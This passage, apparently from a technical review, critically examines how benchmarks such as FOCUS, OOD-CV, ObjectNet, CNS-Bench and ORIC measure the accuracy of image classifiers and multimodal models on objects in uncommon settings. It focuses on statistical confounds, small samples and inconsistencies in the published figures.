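A larger p gives more weight to the strongest responses. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), which applies the method to medical data, describes the steps. For each class, the method records the smallest and largest value that every entry takes on familiar data. The network then predicts a class for a new image, and the method compares the image's entries with the recorded ranges for that class. If the entry for filters A and B always fell between 6 and 20 for dogs, a value of 5 counts as a deviation. The method adds up the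 deviations in each layer, puts the layers on a common scale, and sums them into a total for the image. The usual threshold is the total that 95% of familiar images stay below, and any image above it counts as out-of-distribution.

The method is attractive because it needs no examples of unusual images and works on an already trained network. Sastry and Oore report that it generally matched or beat the best existing detectors on images far from the training data, such as those from a different dataset. A dog on snow differs much less from the training data, so a method that does well on distant images may still fail to tell one setting from another.

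The check supports the division into common and uncommon settings only if the network flags an object more often in its uncommon settings than in its common ones. For dogs, the share of images flagged ranges only from 26% to 33% across all locations, so the rate in an uncommon location (forest, rocks or snow) could exceed the rate in a common one by at most seven points. Some of that spread is presumably chance, since even a group as large as the 790 indoor dogs has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

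With the usual threshold, the detector flags about 5% of familiar images by design. If Kattakinda and Feizi kept that threshold, it flagged dogs at five times that rate even in the location where it flagged them least. Something other than location must then be making these pictures look unfamiliar to the network. They came from Bing several years after ImageNet's, with different cameras, compression and editing, and a measure built on textures would be sensitive to all of those differences.

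The rates differ much more between objects than between locations. This fits the same explanation, because ImageNet covers some objects better than others. Its 1,000 categories include well over a hundred for dogs but none for true deer, only for relatives such as the impala and the gazelle. Deer may therefore be unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet in any location, including on grass. Comparing rates across objects would mix the effect of an unfamiliar animal with that of an unfamiliar place, so only comparisons within an object can test the division into common and uncommon settings.

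Another difficulty is that the method compares an image with the class the network predicted, which may be wrong. If the network mistakes a swimming dog for an otter, the method uses the recorded ranges for otters, which the image is more likely to exceed. The flagging rate would then rise wherever the classifier makes more mistakes. Even a clear pattern in the expected direction would partly reflect the classifier's lower accuracy in uncommon settings, which was already known, although the check was meant to justify calling those settings uncommon.

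The check also has no bearing on the first ground, because a network's activations depend on its training images, not on how often horses stand in stables. It adds very little overall, and the division rests mainly on the researchers' judgement. That judgement is surely right for ships on grass, regardless of what the detector outputs.

### Small groups and numbers that disagree

Dividing the 21,000 photographs in FOCUS by object, time, weather and location leaves some groups almost empty. The dataset has only two deer, three frogs, seven ships and ten trucks in rain. Classifying one more truck correctly would raise the accuracy on trucks in rain by ten points. Scores for such small groups have such wide confidence intervals that they mean little. Cars make up just over half of all the rain photographs, so the average accuracy in rain mostly reflects the accuracy on cars.

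For scoring, Kattakinda and Feizi sort the photographs into eight groups, one for each combination of common or uncommon location, weather and time of day. The group with nothing uncommon has 14,144 photographs, and the other seven have 6,669 in total. Only 862 of those 6,669 (13%) have an uncommon time of day, so a classifier could do badly at night without much effect on its overall score in uncommon settings.

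The total printed with the eight groups is 3,089 higher than their sum, but the sum matches the size the researchers give for the whole dataset. The total may count photographs with several locations more than once, but this is a guess.

The size of the smallest group appears as 21 photographs in one place and 35 in another. This doesn't affect the overall results, but a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by almost five percentage points if it has 21 photographs and about three if it has 35.

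The number of horses in daylight is also wrong. Every photograph has exactly one entry for time and one for weather, counting "none" as an entry, so the horse counts by time and by weather must add up to the same total. The daytime count is 1,000 too high for that, and such a round difference looks like an error in a single digit. It accounts for only a third of the excess in the grand total.

These errors probably did not affect the accuracies, because a program would have computed those from the labels, not from the printed tables. Anyone who reuses the dataset can recount the groups from the labels.

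Kattakinda and Feizi must have treated night as a common time for frogs. FOCUS has 862 night photographs of the other nine objects, and the four groups with an uncommon time also total 862, so they cannot include the 180 photographs of frogs at night. Treating night as common for frogs is biologically correct, but it shows how much room for judgement the two grounds leave, because a truck at night is no rarer in the world than a frog at night. If frogs had been treated like the other objects, the groups with an uncommon time would have been a fifth larger.

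## Measuring the effect of one factor at a time

Photographs taken at night differ from daytime ones in more than the light. They tend to show different objects in different places, and there are far fewer of them. Any of these differences can produce or hide a gap between a classifier's accuracy at night and by day, even when every photograph has labels for its object and its setting.

### Matching ImageNet's labels to ten objects

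A classifier trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, none of which is simply "dog" or "ship". Kattakinda and Feizi therefore mapped 226 of these labels to the ten objects in FOCUS. A prediction counts as correct if the classifier's highest-scoring label maps to the object in the photograph. Choosing any of the other 774 labels, such as "analog clock" or "carton", always counts as a mistake. They scored CLIP the same way, having it choose among 1,000 captions of the form "a photo of" followed by a label.

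The scoring rule counts a beagle labelled as a poodle as correct, but gives no credit for labelling anything else in the picture. ImageNet has labels for a few kinds of scenery, including "seashore", "lakeside" and "alp", and for many pieces of furniture. A classifier that labels a ship stranded on a beach "seashore" is therefore marked wrong, even though the label accurately describes the photograph. ImageNet has no label for a lawn or a forest, so a classifier can't be marked wrong for naming those settings. This could explain some of the difference in accuracy between photographs taken on beaches and on lawns.

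Counting only the top label can also misrepresent what a classifier has recognised. Suppose it gives "seashore" a probability of 20% and each of five kinds of ship 15%. Its answer is marked wrong, even though the ships total 75%. Adding up the probabilities for each object would make the answer correct, and so would ignoring the 774 unmapped labels, including "seashore". But ignoring those labels relies on the photograph containing one of ten objects, and a system in use would not have that information.

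The map also makes some objects much harder to classify than others. ImageNet has no label for true deer, so a classifier can presumably get a deer right only by naming a relative such as the gazelle. Classifiers will then score badly on deer in any setting, which biases a comparison between settings if one contains more deer than the other.

### The generalisation gap and what it mixes together

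Kattakinda and Feizi group the photographs by how many of their three attributes (time of day, weather and location) are uncommon for the object. The group P₀ has no uncommon attributes, P₁ has one, P₂ has two and P₃ has all three. If accuracy falls from P₀ to P₂, the classifier does worse as the photographs get stranger, but the fall doesn't reveal which attribute is responsible. For that they define a generalisation gap for each attribute *a*:

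$$G_a = \frac{\text{correct predictions in } C(a)}{\text{photographs in } C(a)} - \frac{\text{correct predictions in } UC(a)}{\text{photographs in } UC(a)}$$

Here C(*a*) is the set of photographs in which attribute *a* is common for the object, and UC(*a*) is the set in which it is uncommon. If a classifier correctly classifies 80% of the photographs taken in common weather and 62% of those taken in fog, rain or falling snow, its weather gap is 18 percentage points. A larger gap means the classifier generalises less well.

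The formula places no condition on the other two attributes. A car in a snowstorm usually also has snow on the ground around it, which counts as an uncommon location in FOCUS. Half of the photographs with uncommon weather also have an uncommon location, compared with a quarter of those with common weather. If an uncommon location alone lowered accuracy by 20 points, this difference would add about 5 points to the weather gap. One could avoid this by comparing P₀ with the photographs in which only the weather is uncommon, but that would discard more than half of the photographs with uncommon weather.

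Kattakinda and Feizi were also puzzled that classifiers did better at night than by day on some objects. They suggest that most bad weather in FOCUS occurs in daytime photographs and lowers daytime accuracy by more than darkness lowers accuracy at night. This may be true of particular objects, but it doesn't fit the dataset as a whole. The effect on accuracy depends on the proportion of bad-weather photographs rather than their number, and about 7% of photographs with an uncommon time of day also have uncommon weather, against under 5% of the rest. Location is a slightly better explanation, since 21% of photographs with an uncommon time of day also have an uncommon location, against 27% of the rest. Chance alone may explain the result for some objects, because the samples can be small (only 45 photographs show birds at night).

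### Different objects in different settings

Even if weather and location were the same by day and by night, the objects might not be. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of dogs and 60% of cats, and that darkness makes no difference to either. If dogs make up 80% of the daytime photographs and 20% of the night ones, with cats making up the rest, then:

- daytime accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%;
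- night accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

The formula gives a gap of 18 points, none of which night caused.

The usual remedy is to calculate the accuracy for dogs and for cats separately in each setting, then take the unweighted average of the two. This removes the gap, giving 75% both by day and by night.

An uneven mix of objects can also reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose that darkness lowers accuracy by 5 points, from 90% to 85% for dogs and from 60% to 55% for cats, and that dogs make up 20% of the daytime photographs and 80% of the night ones. Pooled accuracy is then 66% by day and 79% by night, so darkness appears to raise accuracy by 13 points even though it makes both animals harder to recognise. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

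The mix of objects in FOCUS varies with the setting. Cars make up 28% of the photographs taken at an uncommon time of day and 12% of the others. Kattakinda and Feizi pool all ten objects in their main figures, but they also publish a gap for each object, so a reader can average those gaps instead.

A drawback of averaging by class is that a class with hardly any photographs counts as much as one with hundreds. FOCUS has only four photographs of frogs in uncommon weather, so in an average over ten objects, the result on a single one would change the accuracy in uncommon weather by 2.5 points. It would be reasonable to leave frogs out of both sides of the comparison and say so. FOCUS's labels would also allow a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each attribute while holding the object and the other attributes constant.

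Neither method accounts for differences within a class. A plane on water is usually a seaplane, but ImageNet's two aeroplane labels are "airliner" and "warplane". If a classifier mislabels a seaplane, the floats may have contributed to the error as much as the water did. Differences within a class can also make an uncommon setting look easy. This could happen if many of the dogs photographed on snow are huskies, because ImageNet's training pictures probably often show huskies on snow too.

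### How many photographs a score needs

If a classifier gets seven of FOCUS's ten trucks in rain right, its measured accuracy is 70%, but another ten photographs of the same kind could easily have given 50% or 90%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a measured proportion *p* out of *n* photographs, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

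where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For seven out of ten the interval is about 40% to 89%. With 700 out of 1,000 it would be 67% to 73%.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small groups. FOCUS has only two photographs of deer in rain. If a classifier recognised both, the textbook formula would give 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson's formula would give 34% to 100%, a reasonable range for such a small sample.

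Chance still affects the measured accuracy in larger groups. At an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 7 points either way for the 182 photographs in rain and about 3 points for the 862 taken at an uncommon time of day. Near-duplicates among the photographs would make the true margins wider.

Testing two classifiers on the same photographs can make the comparison between them more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose that on the 182 rain photographs, only classifier A is right on 20, only classifier B is right on 8, and both are right or both wrong on the rest. A's lead of 6.6 points is within the margin of error for either score. But if the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur only about 4% of the time.

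Searching a large table for its most striking entry is also risky. Kattakinda and Feizi chart accuracy for every pairing of an object with a time, a weather condition or a location, a total of 190 entries for each classifier. With that many 95% intervals, nine or ten should miss the true value by chance. A surprising score for cats in fog, which is based on seven photographs, probably needs no explanation beyond chance.

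### Keeping only photographs with one unusual feature

Avoiding a mixture of factors is more reliable than adjusting for it afterwards. For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2022) searched the internet for photographs of ten kinds of vehicle and furniture, using odd queries such as "motorbike+batman". They discarded every photograph in which more than one of five factors was unusual: the object's shape, texture, pose and surroundings (which they call context), and the weather. They collected 2,632 photographs this way, and three annotators removed any training images that looked too much like the collected ones.

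Zhao and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on 8,532 ordinary photographs of the ten objects. A ResNet-50 trained this way classified 85.2% of new ordinary photographs correctly. Unusual weather lowered its accuracy by 16.0 percentage points, while unusual context lowered it by only 6.5. They conclude that the network does not rely very much on context.

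Cropping weakens that conclusion, because every photograph was cut to a box around the object before the network classified it. If a boat is standing in a car park, the crop removes most of the car park. It removes much less of any fog or snow, which lie in front of the object as well as around it. The small loss for context may therefore mean only that the crops contained little context.

Their tests of object detectors, which have to find objects in the whole photograph before naming them, support this reading. The score of one widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 72.6% to 35.6% in unusual contexts and to 50.7% in unusual weather. These losses aren't directly comparable with a classifier's, because a detector's score (mean average precision) also depends on how well it locates each object. But unusual contexts lowered the detector's score more than unusual weather did, the reverse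 of the order for classifiers.

*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an expanded version of the dataset with 7,983 collected photographs, some from the Chinese search engine Baidu. It adds a sixth factor, occlusion, which the researchers created by pasting people, animals and plants over 40% to 60% of the object. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on both versions.

| What is unusual | OOD-CV | OOD-CV-v2 |
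|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| Context | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| Weather | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| Texture | 76.2% | 67.6% |
| Shape | 73.2% | 68.7% |
| Pose | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| Occlusion | not tested | 58.5% |

In the new version, the loss from context is 18.8 points and the loss from weather is 12.4, which reverses the original order even though the researchers still cropped the photographs. Some of the text and captions in the second paper repeat conclusions from the first that conflict with the second paper's own figures. It also gives the loss from occlusion as 15.4 points, when its figures imply 25.4. It would therefore be a mistake to cite either version as evidence of whether weather or context matters more.

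The mix of objects, the training settings and most of the photographs all changed at once. The original context set had 4 buses among 444 photographs, and the new one has 289 among 1,643. The mix of objects also differed between factors, as in the example of the dogs and cats, even though the researchers had kept to one unusual factor in each photograph. Furniture made up almost a third of the context set, but the original weather set had no chairs, sofas or dining tables, because hardly anyone photographs those in bad weather.

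The second paper gives margins of only 0.1 to 0.4 points for ResNet-50's scores. These seem to describe how much the scores vary when the researchers retrain the same network. They leave out the uncertainty about which photographs a search finds, and the 13.6-point difference between the two context scores suggests that this uncertainty is much larger.

Testing factors separately can show which weaknesses a remedy reduces. In the original tests, Zhao and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with AugMix, a method that blends each training image with distorted copies of itself. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points in unusual weather and 3.9 in unusual contexts, but fell slightly for unusual shapes and poses. It also rose by 2.4 points on ordinary photographs, so part of the improvement was general. An average over all five factors would have hidden the lack of improvement for shape and pose.

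Testing one factor at a time can also underestimate how badly a classifier does on photographs that are unusual in several ways. In the original data, ResNet-50 lost 11.4 points when only the pose was unusual and 6.5 when only the context was. These add up to 17.9 points, but it lost 24.5 on photographs with both. For pose and weather, the separate losses add up to 27.4 points, and the combined loss was 35.4. A test with only one unusual factor per photograph doesn't cover a car on its side in a snowstorm, which is the kind of scene people worry about in driving.

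### Assigning the setting at random

Selecting photographs by hand controls only the factors that the selectors notice. Random assignment also controls the other factors, on average, because it doesn't depend on how photogenic the object is or how careful the photographer is. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues applied this idea to household objects in *ObjectNet*. They paid 5,982 people to photograph things in their own homes, using a phone app that randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. A worker might have to photograph a chair upside down in the bathroom. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. These cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

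Six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 were all 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on the test photographs than on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. The newer classifiers did better on both sets, but the gap between their scores on the two sets hardly changed. In a preliminary test, seven annotators named about 95% of the objects.

To estimate how much of that drop the background caused, Barbu and colleagues calculated a classifier's accuracy for each kind of object in each room. They ranked the rooms from best to worst for each object, then averaged the accuracies at each rank over all objects. Average accuracy was 15 points higher in the best-ranked rooms than in the worst. The same procedure gave gaps of 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera angle. The researchers argue that accuracy would be nearly equal across the ranks if the factor did not affect the classifier.

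That argument doesn't account for the effect of ranking the rooms separately for each category. Each category has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room, and ResNet-152 was right on only 29% of them. With groups that small, some rooms will do better than others by luck, and the ranking always puts the highest-scoring room first. Even if the room made no difference, the best would beat the worst by about 12 to 15 points on average. The reported gap for background is therefore little or no evidence that background mattered. For the three camera angles, luck would produce a gap of about 9 or 10 points, so the reported gap of 15 is more convincing evidence that angle mattered. Ranking the rooms once, over all objects together, would have largely avoided the problem.

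Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels when they keep only the conditions in which the classifier did best. This result has the same weakness, because conditions chosen after seeing the scores tend to include some that scored well by chance rather than because they were easier. Their retraining experiment is better evidence that ObjectNet is difficult for reasons beyond its unfamiliar style of photograph. After they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet photographs per category, accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 50%. On eleven other datasets, retraining on only eight photographs per category had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points.

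*Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) identified another reason for the low scores. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, whereas a photograph of a mug may also contain a kettle, a plate and a toaster. ObjectNet labels that photograph only "mug", so the prediction "toaster" counts as wrong even if the toaster is in plain view. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs from the 113 shared categories and gave classifiers only the contents of the boxes.

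Borji ran the same code on whole photographs and on boxes isolating the object, and accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs, which were higher than Borji's own scores for them. He suspects that they had averaged predictions over several altered copies of each photograph. He estimates that a drop of 25 to 35 points remains, or at least 15 on the most favourable assumptions. Some of this drop is due to wrong labels, objects half covered by the hand holding them, and objects that he could identify only by reading the writing on them.

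The 20 to 30 points may not come only from hiding an unfamiliar background, because cropping to a box also removes competing objects and enlarges the one that is left, since classifiers shrink or stretch every input to the same size. Another of Borji's experiments suggests that the background remaining inside the box matters less. He trained three copies of a small network on photographs of ten everyday objects from COCO, a standard dataset of cluttered scenes. He gave one copy whole photographs, another the boxes, and the third the objects cut out along their outlines. Their accuracies were 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%. The difference between boxes and outlines is only seven of the 300 test photographs, which could be chance.

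In that sample the box covered about a third of the photograph, and 42% of the box was background. Cropping to a box therefore weakens a test of context but leaves some context in the image. This would be consistent with OOD-CV-v2, where unusual surroundings still lowered accuracy considerably after cropping.

Researchers can't use ObjectNet's method to answer the questions for which Kattakinda and Feizi built FOCUS, because no one can randomly assign ships to settings such as grass. The workers also took every photograph indoors, and the rooms differ from one another much less than a street differs from the sea.

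### Generating the same picture with more and more snow

An image generator can put any object in any weather, and it can also produce a series of pictures that are nearly identical except for the amount of snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to do this for 100 ImageNet categories. For each category and each change they trained a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA adapter, to capture the difference between, say, "dog" and "dog in heavy snow". They add these to the generator's own weights in an adjustable amount:

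$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

When the scale *s* is zero, the generator produces an ordinary picture. Increasing *s* adds more snow. The generator builds a picture in many steps, beginning with its overall layout. The researchers switched the adapter on only after the first quarter of the steps so that the layout would stay the same.

This design has two advantages over collected photographs. Each snowy picture has a counterpart without snow, so the two sets contain the same mix of objects, except where a later filter has removed pictures. The series also shows how much snow it takes to make a classifier fail. Dünkel and colleagues call the smallest scale at which a classifier gives a wrong answer its failure point for that picture. The dataset has 192,168 pictures at six scales, including zero. It covers fourteen changes, six to the weather or air (snow, rain, fog,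 smog, dust and sandstorms) and eight to the style, such as cartoons and tattoos.

The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers. With snow, failures accumulated gradually as the scale rose, but with the cartoon style, many classifiers failed abruptly at about 1.5. They suggest this may be because "comic book" is an ImageNet label. If so, the sudden failure resembles the case of the ship labelled "seashore", in that the classifier named another feature of the picture and was marked wrong.

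Each classifier's score is the total rise in its error rate over the different scales, divided by the same total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. A score of 1 means that a classifier lost as much accuracy as AlexNet, and lower scores are better. The scores below are averages over all fourteen changes for models of broadly similar size, all trained with ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Type | Relative loss |
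|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space model | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 | Vision transformer, newer training method | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | Newer convolutional network | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | Older convolutional network | 0.790 |
| ViT | Vision transformer, original training method | 0.926 |

VMamba, which processes the image as a sequence of patches with a running memory, came first. But DeiT3 and ViT are far apart in the table, even though both are transformers of the same size and patch layout and differ mainly in their training. The table is therefore little evidence that using a transformer makes a classifier more or less robust. Zhao and colleagues likewise found no clear difference in robustness between a transformer and a convolutional network on the original OOD-CV photographs.

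Initial training without labels also seemed to help. Three versions of ViT that first learned from unlabelled ImageNet pictures scored between 0.636 and 0.732, compared with 0.926 for a version trained only with labels. A version first trained on a much larger labelled set scored 0.722. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that learning without labels helps more than additional labelled data, but that holds for only two of the three versions.

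The models' ranking sometimes depended on how strongly the images were altered. When the researchers made pictures look increasingly like paintings, ViT outperformed the other models at a low scale but did worse at a high one. A test with a single level of painting style or snow could therefore favour a model that does worse at another level. FOCUS has this limitation because its "foggy" label covers everything from a light haze to fog that almost hides a car.

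Generated pictures can also be used to check the real ones. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and tested it on generated pictures of the same objects in bad weather. Its accuracy stayed near 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and then declined, most steeply in fog, but it never fell as low as on OOD-CV's real bad-weather photographs. They infer that the real photographs differ from ordinary ones in other ways too, such as image quality and size. Adam Kortylewski is an author of all three papers, so this criticism of OOD-CV comes partly from one of its creators. However, 95% is well above the 85.2% that Zhao and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, so the generated pictures may instead be easier to classify in any weather.

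The more basic limitation is that a generator has learned its own associations from web images. When it adds snow, it may also change the dog's coat or replace a garden with a mountain, if these tend to appear with snow in its training data. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always attribute a failure to the intended change, and that generated pictures differ from photographs in ways that may affect the results. None of their fourteen changes covers night or moves an object to an unusual place such as a lawn, although the same technique could presumably do both.

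A strong adapter can also distort an object beyond recognition. The researchers filtered out such pictures automatically, using CLIP and another network not trained on ImageNet's labels. On pictures that people had checked, the filter caught 88% of the failures and wrongly discarded 12% of the good pictures. Any good pictures it discards are likely to be the more unusual ones, which would make classifiers look more robust than they are. In a user study, about 1% of the pictures that passed the filter didn't show the intended object. That is negligible if those pictures are spread evenly over the six scales, but if they were all at the highest scale, they would make up 6% of the pictures there, and a perfect classifier would appear to lose about 6 points of accuracy.

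## How image classifiers score on objects in uncommon settings

The classifiers that Kattakinda and Feizi tested on FOCUS all date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models perform. More recent work still supports the general finding that classifiers score lower on objects in uncommon settings. When Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds in 2026, all 35 models they tried did worse.

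### The FOCUS results

The table gives the generalisation gaps for two of the eight classifiers, in percentage points.

| Uncommon attribute | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 9 | 0 |
| Weather | 23 | 17 |
| Location | 20 | 15 |

CLIP's gap is smaller in every row. Its gap for time of day is zero, but darkness may still lower its accuracy. The margin of error is about 3 points either way, and the photographs taken at an uncommon time include a larger share of cars. If CLIP's accuracy is 15 points higher on cars than on the other objects, the extra cars alone would offset a loss of about 2.4 points.

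Uncommon weather often comes with an uncommon location, so some of the weather gap is due to location. Before adjusting for this, the weather gap is slightly larger than the location gap for both models. The adjustment reduces the weather gap to about 18 points for ResNet-50 and about 13 for CLIP, but shrinks the location gaps by only about a point, which leaves them slightly larger than the weather gaps. The two versions of OOD-CV also gave different results for which factor hurts classifiers more, and the question is still open after FOCUS.

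Kattakinda and Feizi also found that accuracy fell with each additional uncommon attribute. This pattern may not hold for every combination of attributes, because the photographs are unevenly distributed among them. Location is the uncommon attribute in about four-fifths of the photographs that have only one, and roughly 70% of those with two combine an uncommon location with uncommon weather. The drop from one to two therefore largely reflects adding fog, rain or falling snow to an uncommon location. Only a few dozen photographs have all three uncommon attributes, so the drop from two to three has a margin of error of 15 points or more.

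### Highest accuracy and smallest gap

EfficientNet-b7, the larger of the two EfficientNets, was the most accurate of the eight classifiers, while CLIP had the smallest gap in accuracy between common and uncommon settings. A classifier can have a larger gap than another and still be more accurate in both settings. Suppose one classifier gets 92% of photographs right in common settings and 74% in uncommon ones, and another gets 78% and 66%. The first has the larger gap, 18 points against 12, but is still the better choice for a car that has to drive through snow because it also makes fewer mistakes in uncommon settings.

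The gap is useful for finding out how much a classifier's success depends on the usual surroundings, but it doesn't measure how good the classifier is. For example, a program that answered "tabby cat" to every photograph would have a gap of zero for each of the ten objects.

Gaps are also hard to compare between classifiers with different accuracy. Suppose one classifier falls from 96% to 84% and another from 70% to 56%. The first loses fewer points, 12 against 14, but its error rate quadruples from 4% to 16%, while the second's rises by about half, from 30% to 44%. Both measures are valid, so when two classifiers start from different levels, a difference of a few points between their gaps is weak evidence that one relies less on the setting.

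### What else differed between the models

It would be tempting to read the results as a contest between architectures, but the eight models differed in several other ways at once.

Some of EfficientNet-b7's lead may come from its larger input size, which is easy to overlook. It takes images 600 pixels on a side, while ResNet-50 usually takes 224, so it works from about seven times as many pixels. A ship that spans a twentieth of the photograph's width is 30 pixels wide in the larger image and 11 in the smaller. The extra detail could also widen or narrow the gap between common and uncommon settings, since it would help with both distant ships at sea, a common setting, and half-hidden cars in fog, an uncommon one. To test whether resolution explains the lead, one could shrink every photograph to 224 pixels and enlarge it again to 600 before giving it to EfficientNet-b7. If the lead disappeared,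 resolution would account for it.

Training data is a bigger confound for CLIP, because settings that are rare in ImageNet may be common among the web images it learned from. CLIP's smaller gap could come from those images, from learning through captions, or from its architecture, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

CLIP's answers also depend on the wording of the captions it chooses between. ImageNet has two labels called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If the captions were just the label names, these two would be identical, and CLIP would have no way to choose the bird. The other classifiers don't have this problem because they learned each label from example photographs and don't use its name. Poor captions would lower CLIP's accuracy in every setting but perhaps not change its gap much, so its place in the accuracy ranking is less certain than its place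 in the ranking by gap.

### An overall gap that does not fit the others

Kattakinda and Feizi also report an overall gap between common and uncommon settings for each classifier. The gap is 29.8 points for ResNet-50 and 21.6 for CLIP, and in each case this is larger than the gap for any single attribute. These figures are very hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper.

ResNet-50's overall gap of 29.8 points seems too large to fit its separate gaps for location, weather and time, if the overall gap means accuracy on the 14,144 photographs with nothing uncommon minus accuracy on the other 6,669. About 5,600 of those 6,669 have an uncommon location. ResNet-50 scores 20 points lower on them than on photographs in common locations, nearly all of which have nothing else uncommon about them. That accounts for about 17 points of the overall gap. To reach 29.8, ResNet-50 would have to score about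 60 points lower than normal on the remaining 1,100 or so, in which only the weather or the time is uncommon, but its published gaps for weather and time are 23 and 9 points. CLIP would have to score about 40 points lower on those photographs to reach its own overall gap, and its published gaps are 17 and 0.

The gap for all three attributes combined should be at most about 24 points for ResNet-50 and 17 for CLIP. It could be larger only if the classifiers did better than average on photographs with two or three uncommon attributes, but they did worse on these.

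The most likely explanation is that the published gaps give equal weight to each of the seven groups with at least one uncommon attribute, so that a group of a few dozen photographs counts as much as one of about 5,000. Each attribute is uncommon in four of the seven groups. If the effects of the attributes added up, the equally weighted gap would be four-sevenths of the sum of the three gaps. For ResNet-50 that is 4/7 × (9 + 23 + 20) = 29.7, almost exactly the published figure. For CLIP it is 4/7 × (0 + 17 + 15) = 18.3, which is 3 points below the published figure. The effects may not add up this way, so the CLIP mismatch doesn't rule out equal weighting, but one good match out of two could also be luck. The code that produced the figures would show how the groups were weighted.

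CLIP is ahead of ResNet-50 by about 7 or 8 points whatever the answer is, but the size of the effect does depend on it. The figure of 29.8 points probably overstates, by at least a fifth, how much accuracy ResNet-50 loses on a typical photograph with something uncommon in it.

### Scores on stranger pictures

Most FOCUS images show an ordinary object in an unusual place. In D2O, a set of odd pictures that Borji published in 2023, the object itself is often unusual as well, such as a clay elephant or a cartoon banana. Borji tested ten models, from AlexNet to a vision transformer called DeiT, on the 29 categories that D2O shares with ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy averaged about 30% across models and categories, and the correct label was among the model's five highest-scoring ones about half the time.

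The best of the ten models was a ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, that had first been trained to predict the hashtags on billions of social media images. It scored about 60%, some 20 points more than the runner-up, a vision transformer called DeiT. Borji separately tested Swin, another vision transformer, which scored 58.2%. This makes the benefit of training on hashtags less clear than the 20-point lead suggests, although some versions of Swin were also trained on more than the usual ImageNet images.

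The ResNeXt's accuracy fell by about 25 points, from 85.4% on ImageNet to 60% on these photographs. Borji describes a drop of about 30 points by comparing the 60% with 91%, the best ImageNet accuracy at the time, which a different model achieved. Even the 25-point drop is an imperfect comparison, because the photographs cover 29 categories and ImageNet covers 1,000.

Some of the low scores are due to the labels. The five hardest categories were kites, rabbits, squirrels, turtles and mushrooms. Models often took the kites for parachutes, balloons or umbrellas, which suggests that the pictures show toy kites, whereas ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey. A model trained on ImageNet has no correct label to give a toy kite. The problem is milder for mushrooms. ImageNet has separate labels for several kinds, including agarics and boletes, but D2O's published list of matching labels doesn't include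 them, so a correct "agaric" would presumably count as an error. These label problems make the ranking of categories by difficulty unreliable, but they barely affect the overall average, since leaving out a category that scored zero would only raise it from 30% to 31%.

Borji also ran the same models on 11 categories from ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Their average accuracy was about 5%, and the ResNeXt reached about 40%. Models similar to the ResNet-50 are bound to score low on such a set. D2O wasn't filtered this way, so the 30% score on it better indicates how models do on unusual pictures generally.

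He also tried commercial services on categories that ImageNet lacks. Microsoft's object detector found the person in 27.4% of 1,217 pictures, and Google's MediaPipe found the face in 50.5% of 289. Some of the misses may be reasonable, because the people in D2O include figures made of wire, clay and matches, which a detector built for photographs of living people might not detect. Like the rest of D2O, these pictures test odd appearances more than uncommon settings.

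### Missed and invented objects in multimodal language models

When the surroundings are misleading, a multimodal language model can miss an object that is there or report one that isn't. FOCUS can only detect the first kind of failure, because every photograph in it contains the object. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests for both. In one of its examples, GPT-5 failed to recognise a train in an office, although it found a computer mouse there. In another, the model reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

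The test has 1,000 questions about objects that are present in COCO images and 1,000 about objects that are absent, all of the form "Is there a train in the image?" To find surprising objects, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a written list of the larger objects in each image and asked whether each smaller object would normally appear with them. Those it classed as unusual could go into the test. To find absent objects that seemed plausible, they used CLIP to pick a similar-looking image, then to rank the absent objects by how well their names matched it. A manual check of 300 questions found errors in 2%.

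They tested 18 multimodal models and two open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for any object the user names. The table shows error rates for some of them. The multimodal models' figures are averages over four wordings of the question.

| Model | Missed objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 18.5% | 32.4% |
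| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8% | 8.4% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 36.9% | 18.6% |
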